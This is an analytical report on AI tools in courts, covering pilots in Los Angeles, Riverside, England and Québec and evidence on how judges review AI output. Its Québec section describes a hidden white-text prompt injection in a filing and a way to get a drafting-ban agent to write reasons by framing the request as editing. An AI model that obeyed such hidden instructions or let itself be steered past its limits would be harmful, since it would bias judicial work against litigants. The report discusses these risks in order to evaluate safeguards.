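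The experiment was not a fair test of a bench memorandum. One summary said only that the defendant had wrongly tried to collect a debt by giving the plaintiff false information. One question asked in which state the debt company had an address for service, so the students had to go back to the complaint. A ten-page memorandum would have answered more of the questions. The experiment also used only complaints whose summaries two lawyers had both rated ready to publish, a standard met by 58 in a sample of 100, so it cannot show what happens when a summary is bad.

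Highlighting reduces the time a reader spends searching, while a summary saves time mainly if the judge then reads less of the file. Any fact the summary omits would be in the pages the judge skips. If the judge checks every sentence against its source and then reads the rest of the file for omissions, the summary may take more time than it saves. Highlighting can speed up part of that checking. Nielsen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two legally trained editors reviewed AI summaries in 83 seconds each with highlighting and 148 without it.

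### Learned Hand in Los Angeles and Riverside

Learned Hand, the most ambitious of the tools being tested in California, condenses case files and drafts rulings. A user uploads the papers or connects the court's case management system, and the program prepares material for a particular type of motion. According to *Learned Hand AI*, a Legaltech Hub directory entry, it extracts the facts, identifies the disputed issues, sorts the parties' arguments and applies the jurisdiction's legal standard for that motion. It then drafts a research memo, an issue analysis or a proposed order, which the user can edit or export to Word.

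Users can click on a statement in a draft to see its source in the case file. Learned Hand promised "multiple verification passes" when it announced the Los Angeles partnership on 18 March 2026. One feature checks citations in the parties' papers and in the program's own drafts. It checks whether the cited case exists, whether the page reference is right and whether the ruling supports the point. Another, called Deep Verify, compares every sentence of a generated order with the sources it cites, according to *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings*, radio station KFI AM 640's summary of a Los Angeles Times report.

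These checks should catch many invented citations and misquoted exhibits. But they test the sentences already in a draft, so every line of the oven summary would pass. Neither the company's announcement nor the directory entry describes a check for omissions. The company has not published its results on accuracy or bias, so outsiders cannot tell how summaries from its mix of commercial models would compare with those in the Gavel benchmark.

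The Los Angeles contract costs about $314,000, or about $52,000 for each of the six judges, and the pilot is due to run into early 2027. The judges and their research attorneys concentrate on civil motions, including summary judgment and the approval of class-action settlements. Riverside pays $10,000 for a trial by seven attorneys, about $1,400 each. Jason Galkin, the court's chief executive, told CalMatters that they were "kicking the tires on the product" and did not use it to draft tentative rulings. Riverside has set no criteria for expanding the trial because it first wants to know whether the tool helps staff at all.

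### Decided motions and live cases

The Los Angeles court's public statements are hard to reconcile. The court says it tests the tool on motions it has already decided, and a spokesperson told CalMatters that it is "several months, if not years" from putting such a tool into use. But Slayton, the court's executive officer, described judges and research attorneys using it to help draft tentative rulings, which motions already decided don't need. Court officials also told the Los Angeles Times that judges must review and edit any AI draft before it becomes a tentative ruling. Officials may have been describing practice drafts and the rules for a later phase. The contract permits live tests, and both courts refused to say whether plaintiffs know of any testing on their cases.

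Tests on decided motions cannot harm a litigant, and the court already has a human memorandum and a ruling to compare with the tool's work. Michigan's Supreme Court started this way. Learned Hand (2025) reports that pilot users there compared its output with the court's own work from past cases before the court signed a contract, but gives no figures.

Such a test can also mislead. If the original memorandum and the tool both miss the supplier's email, their agreement makes the tool appear to have done well. The test also cannot show whether a draft changes a judge's mind if that judge has already ruled on the motion. To measure that effect, the court could give old files to judges who do not know the outcome, include a draft for only some of the judges, and compare their rulings.

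Slayton said the court would evaluate the tool every quarter but did not explain how. The court should therefore have completed about three reviews by the end of November 2026, but it does not appear to have published any. A spokesperson said the court holds the tool to the same expectations as law clerks and research attorneys, including accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing. These standards are reasonable but don't include a way to measure the tool's performance. A court could do so by having a research attorney count the material facts in a file that the tool's summary omits.

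### Criminal cases

The contract includes a plan for testing the tool in the criminal, family and probate divisions. It names two kinds of criminal motion: motions to suppress, which ask a judge to stop the prosecution from using certain evidence, and motions for post-conviction relief, which ask a court to reconsider a conviction or sentence. KFI, which mentioned only post-conviction relief, reported that the software was not in use in any criminal proceedings. Samantha Jessner, the judge who chairs the court's technology advisory committee, had only recently learned that the tool might be used beyond civil cases.

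At a lunch for judges in March, the two judges who lead the criminal branch said the tool could generate tentative decisions on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, according to a judge who was there. The act lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased, and the tentative decisions would either deny a prisoner's petition or let it proceed. Slayton and Learned Hand's founder, Klapper, denied any such plans. A court spokesperson later confirmed that the contract permits this use but said that it had "not commenced in any way".

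This would be a much riskier use than civil motions. In the oven case, the bakery's lawyer would read the tentative ruling and bring up the email at the hearing. A prisoner's petition goes directly to the court, which appoints a lawyer only if it finds merit. If a summary leaves out the one remark by a juror or police officer that supports the petition, the prisoner may have no lawyer to notice the omission before the judge denies the petition. Elizabeth Lashley-Haynes, a deputy public defender who specialises in these cases, called the idea "highly problematic and bordering on unethical", partly because so much depends on the racial meaning of particular words. Klapper said the company would have to test such a module for bias and develop it with the court.

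When the company asked which tasks caused the most trouble, the Riverside court suggested criminal matters with "the largest paper records", such as petitions from people sentenced to death. Staff would save the most reading there, but most models in the Gavel benchmark left out more as the files grew, and its longest group of files had only about 1,000 pages.

### The Crown Court assistants

In June 2026, the government announced AI legal assistants for the Crown Court, which tries serious criminal cases in England and Wales. The assistants are meant to help judges, lawyers and court staff with case management, listing and administration. Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026) presents them as a response to record backlogs.

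The technology for the assistants was "yet to be developed" on 10 June, according to New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026), which mentions no model, start date or participating court. Nobody could therefore have measured anything about the assistants by then. The Ministry of Justice promised to build the technology with legal experts and test it in "highly controlled environments".

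Despite their name, the assistants' announced tasks do not include summarising evidence or drafting rulings. Listing, which means deciding which case gets a courtroom and when, affects how long a defendant waits in custody, but a bad decision is at least visible in the court's calendar. If the ministry later adds case summaries, it will face the same problem of omission as Los Angeles, in cases where people can go to prison. Ian Jeffery, the chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, called for a thorough evaluation of the pilot. That would be easier if the ministry recorded how long these tasks take and how often they go wrong before introducing the assistants.

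### The draft as a reference point

Even a complete and accurate draft could influence the judge too much. A Los Angeles judge outside the pilot told reporters that a tentative decision from AI becomes "your reference point" even if you do not adopt it. This effect is called anchoring. Hochman, the district attorney, also worries about judges receiving a proposed outcome before they have formed a view.

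The court replies that human staff have long written such drafts, and that their help does not displace the judge's independent role. This is a fair description of how courts work, but it does not answer Hochman, whose point was about human drafts. KFI AM 640 quotes him as saying that a tentative ruling from a judicial assistant or law clerk already "greatly influences" the judge. If he is right, courts have long tolerated anchoring, and the remaining question is whether an AI draft makes it worse.

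Relying on an AI draft probably does differ in some ways from relying on a research attorney's work. A judge who has worked with a research attorney for years knows her leanings, such as being hard on late filings, and can ask her what she left out and why. A program can also answer follow-up questions, but its explanation may not reflect how it chose the facts. Different research attorneys' leanings partly cancel out across a court, while those of a shared program would recur, as Schwartz warned about mistakes. If the research attorney also starts from the AI draft, the judge loses a second reader who has approached the file independently.

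Learned Hand can also use samples of a judge's writing to help structure and draft a ruling. This saves editing, but a judge may find it harder to be critical of text that sounds like their own. Nobody has published a test of this in the pilot, though it would be easy to run one by switching the feature on for only some drafts.

Klapper concedes that his program may be biased but argues that people can test it for bias more easily than they can test a human clerk. A court could run the same file through the program a hundred times with one detail changed, which would be impractical with a research attorney. Research attorneys also rarely have time for a second draft, whereas a program can write one for each side at almost no extra cost, so the judge starts with two reference points instead of one.

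In the experiment with law students, neither the summaries nor the highlighting changed how strongly the students thought the plaintiff should win, which is slightly reassuring. But the summaries were one sentence long and recommended no outcome, so the result may not apply to draft rulings. It is more relevant to a limited use of AI, in which the program prepares the facts and arguments but leaves out the conclusion.

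In *The Order of Work*, Schlegel, an American judge, proposes a procedure along these lines. A clerk first reads the parties' briefs and certifies that the initial analysis is complete. This certification unlocks the tools that build a timeline, set out the competing arguments and list the exhibits with a short description of each. The resulting bench memorandum contains no conclusions. In the oven case, a clerk who had read the bakery's brief would probably already know about the email and could see at once that the timeline lacked it. The procedure saves less time than a finished draft would, because somebody still has to read the briefs.

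## Limiting what the tool may do: the Québec trial

Schlegel's procedure keeps AI away from the conclusion by controlling when court staff may use each tool. The Superior Court of Québec tried to do the same by giving judges tools that could do very little. From 8 December 2025 to 16 March 2026, 22 of its judges used nine "agents" in their daily work. Each agent was a chatbot with its own instructions and usually its own documents, not a program that acts by itself. Judges opened one agent to find an article of the Civil Code and another to translate a paragraph.

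The Superior Court of Québec had set the limits three months earlier in its *Artificial intelligence governance framework* (2025). Judges could use the agents for language help, translation, technical problems, and finding passages in statutes and internal documents. The agents had to decline requests to help with a decision, draft any part of a judgment, interpret a text, summarise a long text or give a legal opinion.

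### Nine agents and their limits

Four agents each had the full text of one statute: the Civil Code, the Code of Civil Procedure, the Criminal Code, or the Bankruptcy and Insolvency Act. A fifth had the Blue Book, a family-law guide for the court's judges. All five had to reproduce the relevant passages word for word. The Superior Court of Québec's *Evaluation Report* (2026) is not quite consistent about the Civil Code agent's function. One table lists it as finding and reproducing articles, but another lists it as "research and explanation" of them, and it is hard to explain an article without interpreting it.

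The other four agents formatted citations according to the court's own guide, solved technical problems, revised texts, and translated between French and English. The court enforced its limits in different ways:

| Limit | What enforced it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No web search | A setting in Microsoft Copilot Studio | Little, as long as the setting stayed off |
| No automatic access to files | No connection to the judge's device | The judge could paste in anything |
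| One task per agent | Instructions, usually with a separate set of documents | The model could stray from its task |
| Statutes word for word | Instructions, with the full text supplied | The model could misquote or leave out an article |
| No summaries of long texts | Instructions and a cap on text length | The judge could submit the text in pieces |
| No draft judgments, interpretation or opinions | Instructions | The judge could present drafting as editing |
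| No confidential case material | A rule for the judges | Nobody could check whether they followed it |

The first two limits are the most dependable because they do not rely on how the model interprets a sentence. For example, an agent without a web search tool cannot browse the web, whatever the judge types.

The court also blocked the agents' access to the model's general knowledge but, as with JudgeGPT, the model could still add material from its training. Two agents, the Writing Assistant and the Translator, had no documents and relied entirely on the model.

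### Getting around an instruction

JudgeGPT's standing instruction is a system instruction, which is text that the program puts before whatever the user types. Training makes the model likely to prioritize this text but does not guarantee that it will, and the court describes no separate program that checked replies before the judge saw them.

The Writing Assistant will probably decline if a judge types "write my reasons for dismissing this claim". But a judge could instead paste in "contract required notice in 30 days, letter came after 48, no excuse, dismiss" and ask for three clear paragraphs. That looks like a request to improve a text, which is the agent's purpose, but the result would be a set of reasons for judgment. A judge could do this without intending to break any rule. The Superior Court of Québec concedes that instructions are not foolproof against determined users, and it also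 relied on training and on judges' professional duties.

Some uses came close to the limits. Six of the 19 judges who answered the final survey said they had used the agents to summarise texts or documents. These may have been short texts, which the rules allowed, but the court does not discuss this. At weekly meetings, judges also shared unplanned uses, such as transcribing scanned handwritten notes. A judge's handwritten notes are often about a case, and the court does not say whether any such cases were over.

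A party's lawyer could also interfere by putting white text on a white page that tells any AI system to describe the client's evidence as convincing. A judge who copies the page into an agent would not see the text, but the model would process it along with the court's instructions. Québec's courts later warned their judges about such hidden instructions. The warning appears in the Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, joint guidelines that the four chief justices signed on 31 August 2026.

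The court published no figures on how often the agents declined forbidden requests, although refusing them was the distinctive feature of the agents' design. It could have measured this by sending each agent a few dozen such requests, some disguised as editing, and counting the refusals.

### Mostly editing and translation

The judges opened 893 sessions, about 41 each, or roughly three a week. The table shows how many sessions they opened with each agent and how each agent did in the court's internal tests. A dash means the court did not grade that agent's completeness.

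| Agent | Sessions | Change in use | Test score out of 10 | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Assistant | 479 | +565% | 9.3 | — |
| Translator | 154 | +267% | 9.8 | — |
| Code of Civil Procedure | 67 | +49% | 8.9 | 70% |
| Civil Code | 54 | +116% | 9.0 | 70% |
| IT Technician | 40 | +25% | 8.6 | 70% |
| Blue Book | 38 | +36% | 7.0 | 40% |
| Citation Agent | 33 | +74% | 8.8 | 90% |
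| Criminal Code | 17 | −15% | 7.8 | 50% |
| Bankruptcy Act | 11 | −45% | 9.0 | 80% |

The Writing Assistant and the Translator accounted for 71 percent of the sessions. They were also the only agents with broad instructions, because the court could not easily confine writing and translation to one format. The four statute agents, whose limits were much tighter, had 149 sessions, fewer than seven per judge in three months. The trial is therefore better evidence of whether judges like an AI editor than of how well a tightly restricted tool works.

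The court writes that use of every agent grew, and takes this as a sign of lasting adoption, not novelty, but its own table shows that use of two agents fell. It also credits the Translator with the strongest growth, although the Writing Assistant's growth was twice as high. The court does not say which periods it compared. The first weeks included Christmas, and one group of judges did not yet have access, so total use could have risen even if no judge's habits changed.

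In the final survey, 16 of the 19 respondents (84 percent) agreed the agents helped them do certain tasks more efficiently. Twelve (63 percent) wanted the court to offer the agents to all its judges. Nine (47 percent) said the answers needed significant verification. Four disagreed, although the rules required judges to verify everything. Those four may have been thinking of revised text, which its author can check quickly.

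The court did not time any task. In a survey after two months, 76 percent of respondents reported moderate or significant time savings, but 65 percent felt that their workload had stayed the same. Both can be true if the agents saved a few minutes on some tasks.

The restrictions made the agents less useful for legal research. The judges also had early access to the CAIJ Companion, an AI research tool from Québec's Centre d'accès à l'information juridique, and 71 percent of those in the two-month survey considered it more reliable for research than the agents. Some participants complained that the tight settings significantly limited the agents' use. The court lists as a risk that judges may be drawn to more powerful commercial tools, and it ran the trial partly to keep them away from such tools.

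### The judges who lost access

Forty-two judges had volunteered. The court sorted them by area of law, region and comfort with technology, and drew 22 at random within these categories. It divided the 22 into three groups. One had access throughout, one lost access before the end and one received access later. The design borrows from "stepped-wedge" trials in medicine, in which every clinic eventually gets a new treatment but at different times, so those still waiting serve as a comparison.

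To use that comparison, the court would have had to measure all the judges' work at the same moment, for example by timing a standard translation while the late group was still waiting. It took no such measurement. It had also planned a control group but dropped it because the weekly meetings and individual support took too much effort. What remains is a comparison of opinions at the end:

| Answer in the final survey | Access throughout (7 judges) | Access withdrawn (6) | Late access (6) |
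|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient at certain tasks | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| A concrete contribution to my practice | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Compatible with the judicial function | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Positive experience overall | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| In favour of some expansion | 6 | 3 | 6 |

The Superior Court of Québec concludes that continuous access matters more than when access starts. The gap in overall experience between the judges who lost access and the others is probably real. If the 13 positive answers had been distributed among the 19 judges by chance alone, the group that lost access would have received at most one of them about three times in 1,000.

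The reason for the gap is less certain. Only two of the six judges who lost the agents missed them in their work afterwards, so it would be odd if the loss had spoiled the whole experience. The court says most did not miss the agents because they had not yet come to depend on the tool, and only one of the six thought the access had lasted long enough. But these judges may also have found the agents less useful from the start. The court does not report how it assigned judges to the groups, so the groups may already have differed in enthusiasm.

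### Exact quotations and incomplete answers

The project team also put ten questions to each agent and graded the answers. All 50 answers from the statute and Blue Book agents quoted the expected passage word for word, but with only 50 questions, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. When the first answer was incomplete, the team allowed a follow-up question, which a judge in a hurry might not ask.

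Only four of the Blue Book agent's ten answers were complete. If a judge asked when a parent may stop paying child support, for example, the agent might quote the section on children who have finished school but leave out the one on adult children with a disability. The quotation would be accurate, but a judge who mostly hears commercial cases might not realise that a second section exists.

It is unclear how often the agent left out relevant law. The court writes that the agent did not always cover the full question and that its answers lacked a developed analytical structure, but the agent had been instructed not to analyse anything. The graders may have taken off points because the agent followed this instruction, or because it left out passages, in which case judges received an incomplete account of the law. A court would need to know which of these happened before deciding whether to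 keep the agent.

The Citation Agent got nine of its ten tasks right. In the tenth, it invented the first name of a journal article's author. The agent's only document was a style guide, so the name probably came from the model itself, despite the block on general knowledge. The court gives the agent an average score of 8.8, although nine tens and a zero average 9.0.

The court acknowledges that the questions were idealised and that the graders relied on the question writer's subjective expectations. Judges ask messier questions, so the agents probably did worse in real use.

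### Fewer than ten hallucinations

Across all the sessions and tests, the Superior Court of Québec documented fewer than ten hallucinations, and it calls the problem marginal. Compared with 893 sessions, that is at most about one percent. But the court could count only the hallucinations that people noticed. If they noticed one in four, nine documented cases would mean 36 hallucinations. Nobody could search all the conversations for the rest, because each judge's conversations were visible only to that judge.

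Counting invented sources per session is also a poor measure, because most sessions involved editing or translation, where the agent has little occasion to invent a source. The Citation Agent's tests, in which the graders knew the right answer, produced one invented source in ten tasks. Ten tasks are too few for a reliable rate, but the result shows how much the figure depends on the task and on whether anyone checks.

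The court's own analysis suggests that errors were undercounted. Users rated the Citation Agent very highly despite the invented name, and the court suggests that they "may not notice edge cases". Four of the 19 judges said that the agents had sometimes sent them in a wrong or misleading direction. Chief Justice Marie-Anne Paquette has since described a similar difficulty with documents that litigants file. *L'IA et les tribunaux* (Vernier, 2026) reports that Paquette considers a fabricated citation more insidious than a weak argument because it looks legitimate.

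### No case files

The court banned confidential case material partly because it could not be sure where the agents would process it. Its framework had promised that all data would stay on servers in Canada, and *Canadian Lawyer survey* (Mach, 2026) lists Canadian data residency among the court's criteria for choosing the tool. But according to the evaluation, although the Microsoft environment stored data in Canada, the court could not guarantee that all processing took place there.

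The ban protected litigants, but it also meant the trial did not test file handling. The judges did not use the agents to search exhibits for a payment date, as the students in Los Angeles did with the Default Assistant, or to build a timeline from a case file. The court concludes that AI is viable in judicial work if governance is strict. The trial's evidence supports that conclusion for editing and translation and, more weakly, for looking up statutes.

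No judge reported that AI had influenced a decision, but the ban also makes this reassuring result less informative, because agents that never receive the evidence in a case have little opportunity to influence its outcome. Judges may also fail to notice an influence such as anchoring.

### Retesting after a model update

Before the launch, the model behind Microsoft Copilot changed from what the court calls GPT-4.0 to GPT-4.1. The agents behaved so differently that the team had to test all nine again, which delayed the launch by several weeks. In its shorter summary, the Superior Court of Québec places the update in the middle of the project. Later, the team had to reconfigure and retest some agents because of bugs, which caused interruptions for the judges.

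A model update can loosen or tighten a limit set by instructions, even if nobody edits them. Suppose a judge describes a late claim and asks the Civil Code agent which article applies. One model may quote the article on time limits. A newer one, given the same instruction not to interpret legal texts, may refuse because choosing an article requires some interpretation. Another may quote the article and add that the claim is too late. The ban on web search would still hold after any of these updates because it is a setting.

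Dividing the work among nine agents makes each one easier to control but multiplies the testing. Even ten questions per agent means grading 90 answers after every update, in addition to checking the refusals. The court now recommends tests after each platform update, a quick way for judges to report problems, a procedure for suspending a faulty agent, and permanent staff for this work. It regards maintenance as a recurring cost, which a court buying a chatbot could easily overlook.

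Like the Default Assistant's trial, the Québec trial used GPT-4.1, which is now outdated, so a court that built the same agents today would have to test them from scratch.

### Relying on the justice ministry

The Superior Court had no AI specialists of its own. It does not control its budget or hiring, so it needs the Ministry of Justice's permission to employ any. The ministry provided the Microsoft environment the agents ran in, checked its security, and gave technical and legal support.

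This help created a problem of judicial independence. The court hears criminal and public law cases, in which the state is a party. A government that runs a court's tools could affect what judges read without contacting them. If a ministry technician shortened the Criminal Code agent's answers to save money, a judge might see the article that defines an offence but not the one that provides a defence. The court reports no such interference. It kept the ministry out of decisions about how the agents worked to prevent even indirect influence, but this made it harder to share information and get outside help.

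The judges' questions were sensitive too, since they could reveal doubts about a case before the ruling. According to the Superior Court of Québec, neither its own administration nor ministry staff could see the conversations. The ministry runs the environment, so this protection presumably depends at least partly on settings the ministry controls.

The court's main recommendation is to build its own technical expertise, independent of government and commercial partners. But the ministry would have to authorise and pay for an in-house specialist. That specialist could write the instructions and run the tests, but could not stop Microsoft from changing the model.

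The ministry's role also leaves a gap in the rules. A court spokesperson told Mach that the court has no AI policy for its support staff because they are government employees. The framework required lawyers who assist judges to verify anything the trial's agents produced, but it did not govern those lawyers' use of other tools. A judge whose agent will not draft could therefore still receive a memorandum that a lawyer prepared with a different AI system.

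### Rules without a tool

In April 2026, the court wanted to make the most-used agents permanent. Vernier's *Des balises IA qui disent surtout quoi ne pas faire* (2026) points out that by mid-September, none of Québec's four courts had deployed an authorised and secure tool. The Court of Appeal had also tested commercial legal AI software for several weeks, then barred its judges and staff from using it. The joint guidelines of August therefore place on judges the limits that the trial had tried to build into the software. According to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026), the guidelines are recommendations, made more urgent by a judgment that predates the trial and is now under appeal over suspected AI use.

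The guidelines are stricter than the trial about editing. Judges may use AI to correct the language of texts they have written, but not of draft judgments, which probably rules out some of the work for which an AI editor would be most useful. The guidelines are looser about summaries, since judges may ask for a "strictly descriptive" summary of a document or testimony, with no exception for long ones. The Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec distinguish reporting who said what, and in what order, from choosing what is relevant, which only the judge may do.

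That distinction doesn't hold when a summary is shorter than the original. The summary of the oven dispute would count as descriptive, because it reported only what the documents contained and who had written them. But leaving out the supplier's email meant treating it as irrelevant.

Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer, agrees with the substance of the guidelines but complains that they tell judges what to avoid without explaining how to use AI safely and usefully. He told *Canadian Lawyer* that limiting AI to neutral summaries ignores its strength, which is finding inconsistencies. The Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines, which cover federally appointed judges, including those of the Superior Court, now allow judges to use AI to look for inconsistencies in evidence. The second edition, described in *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* (Vernier, 2026), classes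 this use as high-risk and requires independent verification. It also forbids judges to put court documents into tools outside the court's control, so Superior Court judges can hardly use the permission until their court has its own tool.

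## How judges and staff check the output

Courts in Canada, Pakistan and Los Angeles rely on people to check what AI produces. But reviewers miss some of the AI's errors and sometimes change answers that were right. A court needs to know how often each happens before it can say how much protection the checking gives.

### The error rate after review

Suppose a tool gets a share e of its answers wrong. A reviewer corrects a share c of those wrong answers but also overturns a share f of the right ones. The error rate after review is then

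final error = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

The first part of the formula covers the tool's mistakes that the reviewer misses, and the second covers the mistakes that the reviewer adds. It works only for questions with a right answer, such as when a debtor last paid, and it counts every mistake equally.

In the two invented cases below, a research attorney who works without the tool gets 10 percent of the answers wrong. In the first case, the tool finds payment dates in short debt files and links each date to the page where it appears. In the second, it reports whether long contract files contain evidence on particular points. It gives no links, and the attorney is in a hurry.

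| | Payment dates | Evidence in long files |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's answers that are wrong (e) | 8% | 15% |
| Wrong answers the attorney corrects (c) | 60% | 20% |
| Right answers the attorney overturns (f) | 2% | 2% |
| Tool's mistakes left, per 1,000 answers | 32 | 120 |
| Mistakes the attorney adds, per 1,000 answers | 18 | 17 |
| Final error | 5.0% | 13.7% |
| Error of the attorney without the tool | 10% | 10% |

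In the first case, the attorney makes half as many mistakes with the tool as without it. In the second, the court would be better off without the tool, even though the attorney reviewed every answer.

If the first attorney gets a better tool that is wrong only 2 percent of the time, the final error falls to 2.8 percent. That is lower than before but higher than the tool's error without review, because the attorney fixes 12 mistakes per 1,000 answers and adds about 20. Review reduces the tool's errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × f, which becomes harder as tools improve. Reviewers may also check a better tool less carefully. Judges must still decide for themselves, but a court could ask reviewers to cite a page before they overturn an answer.

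The results that Worledge and colleagues published from the Los Angeles trial give rough estimates of 7.4 percent for e, more than 50 percent for c and about 3 percent or more for f. Students with the tool therefore did better than students without it, despite some over-reliance.

### Checking what is there and what is missing

An AI tool saves time only if checking its output takes less time than doing the work without it. Suppose an attorney needs an hour to write a research memo, and one in four AI memos is so poor that the attorney has to start again. Those rewrites add an average of 15 minutes per memo, so the tool saves time only if checking a memo takes less than 45 minutes.

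How long checking takes depends on the kind of mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American judges, one judge repeated a colleague's story about an AI summary of a transcript that included a witness who had never testified. Anyone can catch this mistake by searching the transcript for the name. If the summary had instead left out a real witness, the colleague would have had no name to search for and would have had to read the transcript.

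An experienced lawyer or paralegal needs about an hour to summarise 25 pages of deposition testimony, according to a rule of thumb in the journal Judicature. A 200-page deposition would therefore take eight hours by hand. If an AI summary contains 60 statements, each with a link, and a law clerk needs a minute to check each one, the clerk will probably have found most of the invented or misquoted testimony after an hour. To find what the summary left out, the clerk also has to read the 200 pages, which takes another five hours at 90 seconds a page. Checking for omissions therefore reduces the time saved from seven hours to two.

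A single correction rate, c, does not show that reviewers may catch false statements more often than omissions. Suppose a tool adds 50 false statements and leaves out 50 important facts. A reviewer might correct 80 percent of the false statements but only 10 percent of the omissions, leaving 10 false statements and 45 omissions. A court that counts only the fake citations its staff catch would overlook those omissions and conclude that its checking works well.

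Legal research can be one-sided in the same way. Butler's *Reimagining justice* quotes Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, who considers bias harder to detect than a made-up citation. If a judge asks for the legal framework in an employment discrimination case, the tool may use real articles but rely more on those from the defence side, because larger firms publish more. Braswell therefore asks her tools for contrary views. This takes little time and gives her something to compare, though they may come from the same lopsided collection.

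Opposing lawyers can also find omissions, and they have a strong reason to look. One judge in the survey, who has had 3,500 to 5,500 cases at a time, admitted that they would probably not notice invented cases in a brief unless the other side pointed them out.

### Anchoring and automation bias

How well a reviewer checks the output also depends on what they see first. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's output without adequate checking. Even a reviewer who does check can be affected by anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer they see.

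Judges are susceptible to anchoring. A Thomson Reuters article on judges' biases describes a study of 167 federal magistrate judges in which anchoring, framing and other biases influenced decisions. A later study found that irrelevant numbers skewed damages and sentences. There is some evidence that judges can compensate for a bias if they know about it and want to correct it.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, directly tested anchoring on AI output. Participants' final judgments moved toward the AI's prediction whether or not it was accurate, and time pressure strengthened this effect. Court staff with four minutes per file may therefore be especially susceptible. More experienced participants relied less on the AI, but the researchers warn that they may also reject correct advice. In the formula, experience could therefore raise both c and f.

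The best field evidence from courts concerns a risk score rather than generated text. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 first hearings after an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin. At these hearings, the judge can release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation.

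| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The recommendation changed relatively few decisions. The judge's decision matched it in three quarters of cases, but the first column shows that the judge would have agreed in about 70 percent of cases anyway. The difference of 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, is probably real.

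Finding out whether the decisions got better is harder, because nobody can observe how a person who had to post cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomly assigning cases to be decided with or without the recommendation partly solves this problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom about 800 would cause no trouble on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to 600 of these 800 without the recommendation and to 580 with it, the judge has demanded unnecessary bail from 20 more people in the second group, even though nobody can identify them. This comparison is valid as long as the recommendation affects people's behaviour only through the judge's decision.

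Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of wrong decisions for any of the three risks. The recommendations alone would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's own decisions. By disagreeing with the harsher tool, the judge kept it from doing much damage, but the tool did not help the judge. The judge also did not seem particularly good at choosing which recommendations to reject. The data were interim, and the researchers present the results as an illustration of their method. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, with some signs that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky.

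Other studies of risk scores mostly had similar results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed these studies in *Man and Machine* and found that the scores had modest effects at most, judges often overrode them, and there was no sign of over-reliance. In one study they discuss, the influence of a tool's recommendations declined over time. Another study, of 62 judges, found that some did better than the algorithm. These judges seemed to make good use of details it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little.

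Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that this should calm fears of automation bias. That seems fair for risk scores, but they left out tools that retrieve or generate legal texts, and the results may not apply to those. At a bail hearing, the judge usually has more information than the score reflects, because the person is in the courtroom and the score uses only a few recorded facts. With a summary of a 1,000-page file, the tool has processed pages that the judge has not read. The judge in Wisconsin could form an independent view and then compare it with the recommendation, whereas a judge who starts from a summary bases their view partly on it. Judges could therefore rely much more on these tools than on risk scores.

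In other ways, text may be safer than a risk score. A judge can open the page behind a linked statement, but can't click on a score of 4 to see where it came from. A summary without a recommended outcome may also anchor a judge less than a number does. Researchers would have to test drafts and summaries separately, and errors would be harder to count because lawyers can disagree about whether a ruling was right, whereas it is clear whether a released defendant came back to court.

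Public opinion may not push courts to check more carefully, because a review that catches almost no errors could still win back most of the trust lost by using an algorithm. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 people, who considered decisions by an algorithm less fair than decisions by a person. The difference disappeared when a person reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, except among Black liberals, for whom it only shrank.

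### What federal judges do

Jaitley and colleagues, mostly at Northwestern University, sent a survey to 502 randomly selected US federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. Of those who replied, 61.6 percent had used at least one of the AI tools listed in the survey for their work, but only 22.4 percent used one weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research, at 30 percent. Two judges said they used AI to draft documents they file in cases, and two said they used it to make decisions.

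The headline figure may overstate how many judges use AI. In a later question, 51 percent chose "I don't use AI in my work", including 15 judges who had already reported using a tool, which would mean that only about half use AI. The margin of error of 9 percentage points accounts for chance in sampling, but not for any difference between the judges who replied and the 390 who didn't. If judges who use AI were twice as likely to reply as those who don't, the true share would be about 45 percent. An article from Thomson Reuters, which sells the tool that the judges used most, cites the survey as evidence of a shift in the courts, but a single survey cannot show a change over time.

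The judges have very different rules for their staff:

| Rule on AI use in chambers | Share of 108 judges |
|---|---|
| Permitted and encouraged | 7.4% |
| Permitted | 25.9% |
| Discouraged but not formally prohibited | 17.6% |
| Formally prohibited | 20.4% |
| No official policy | 24.1% |

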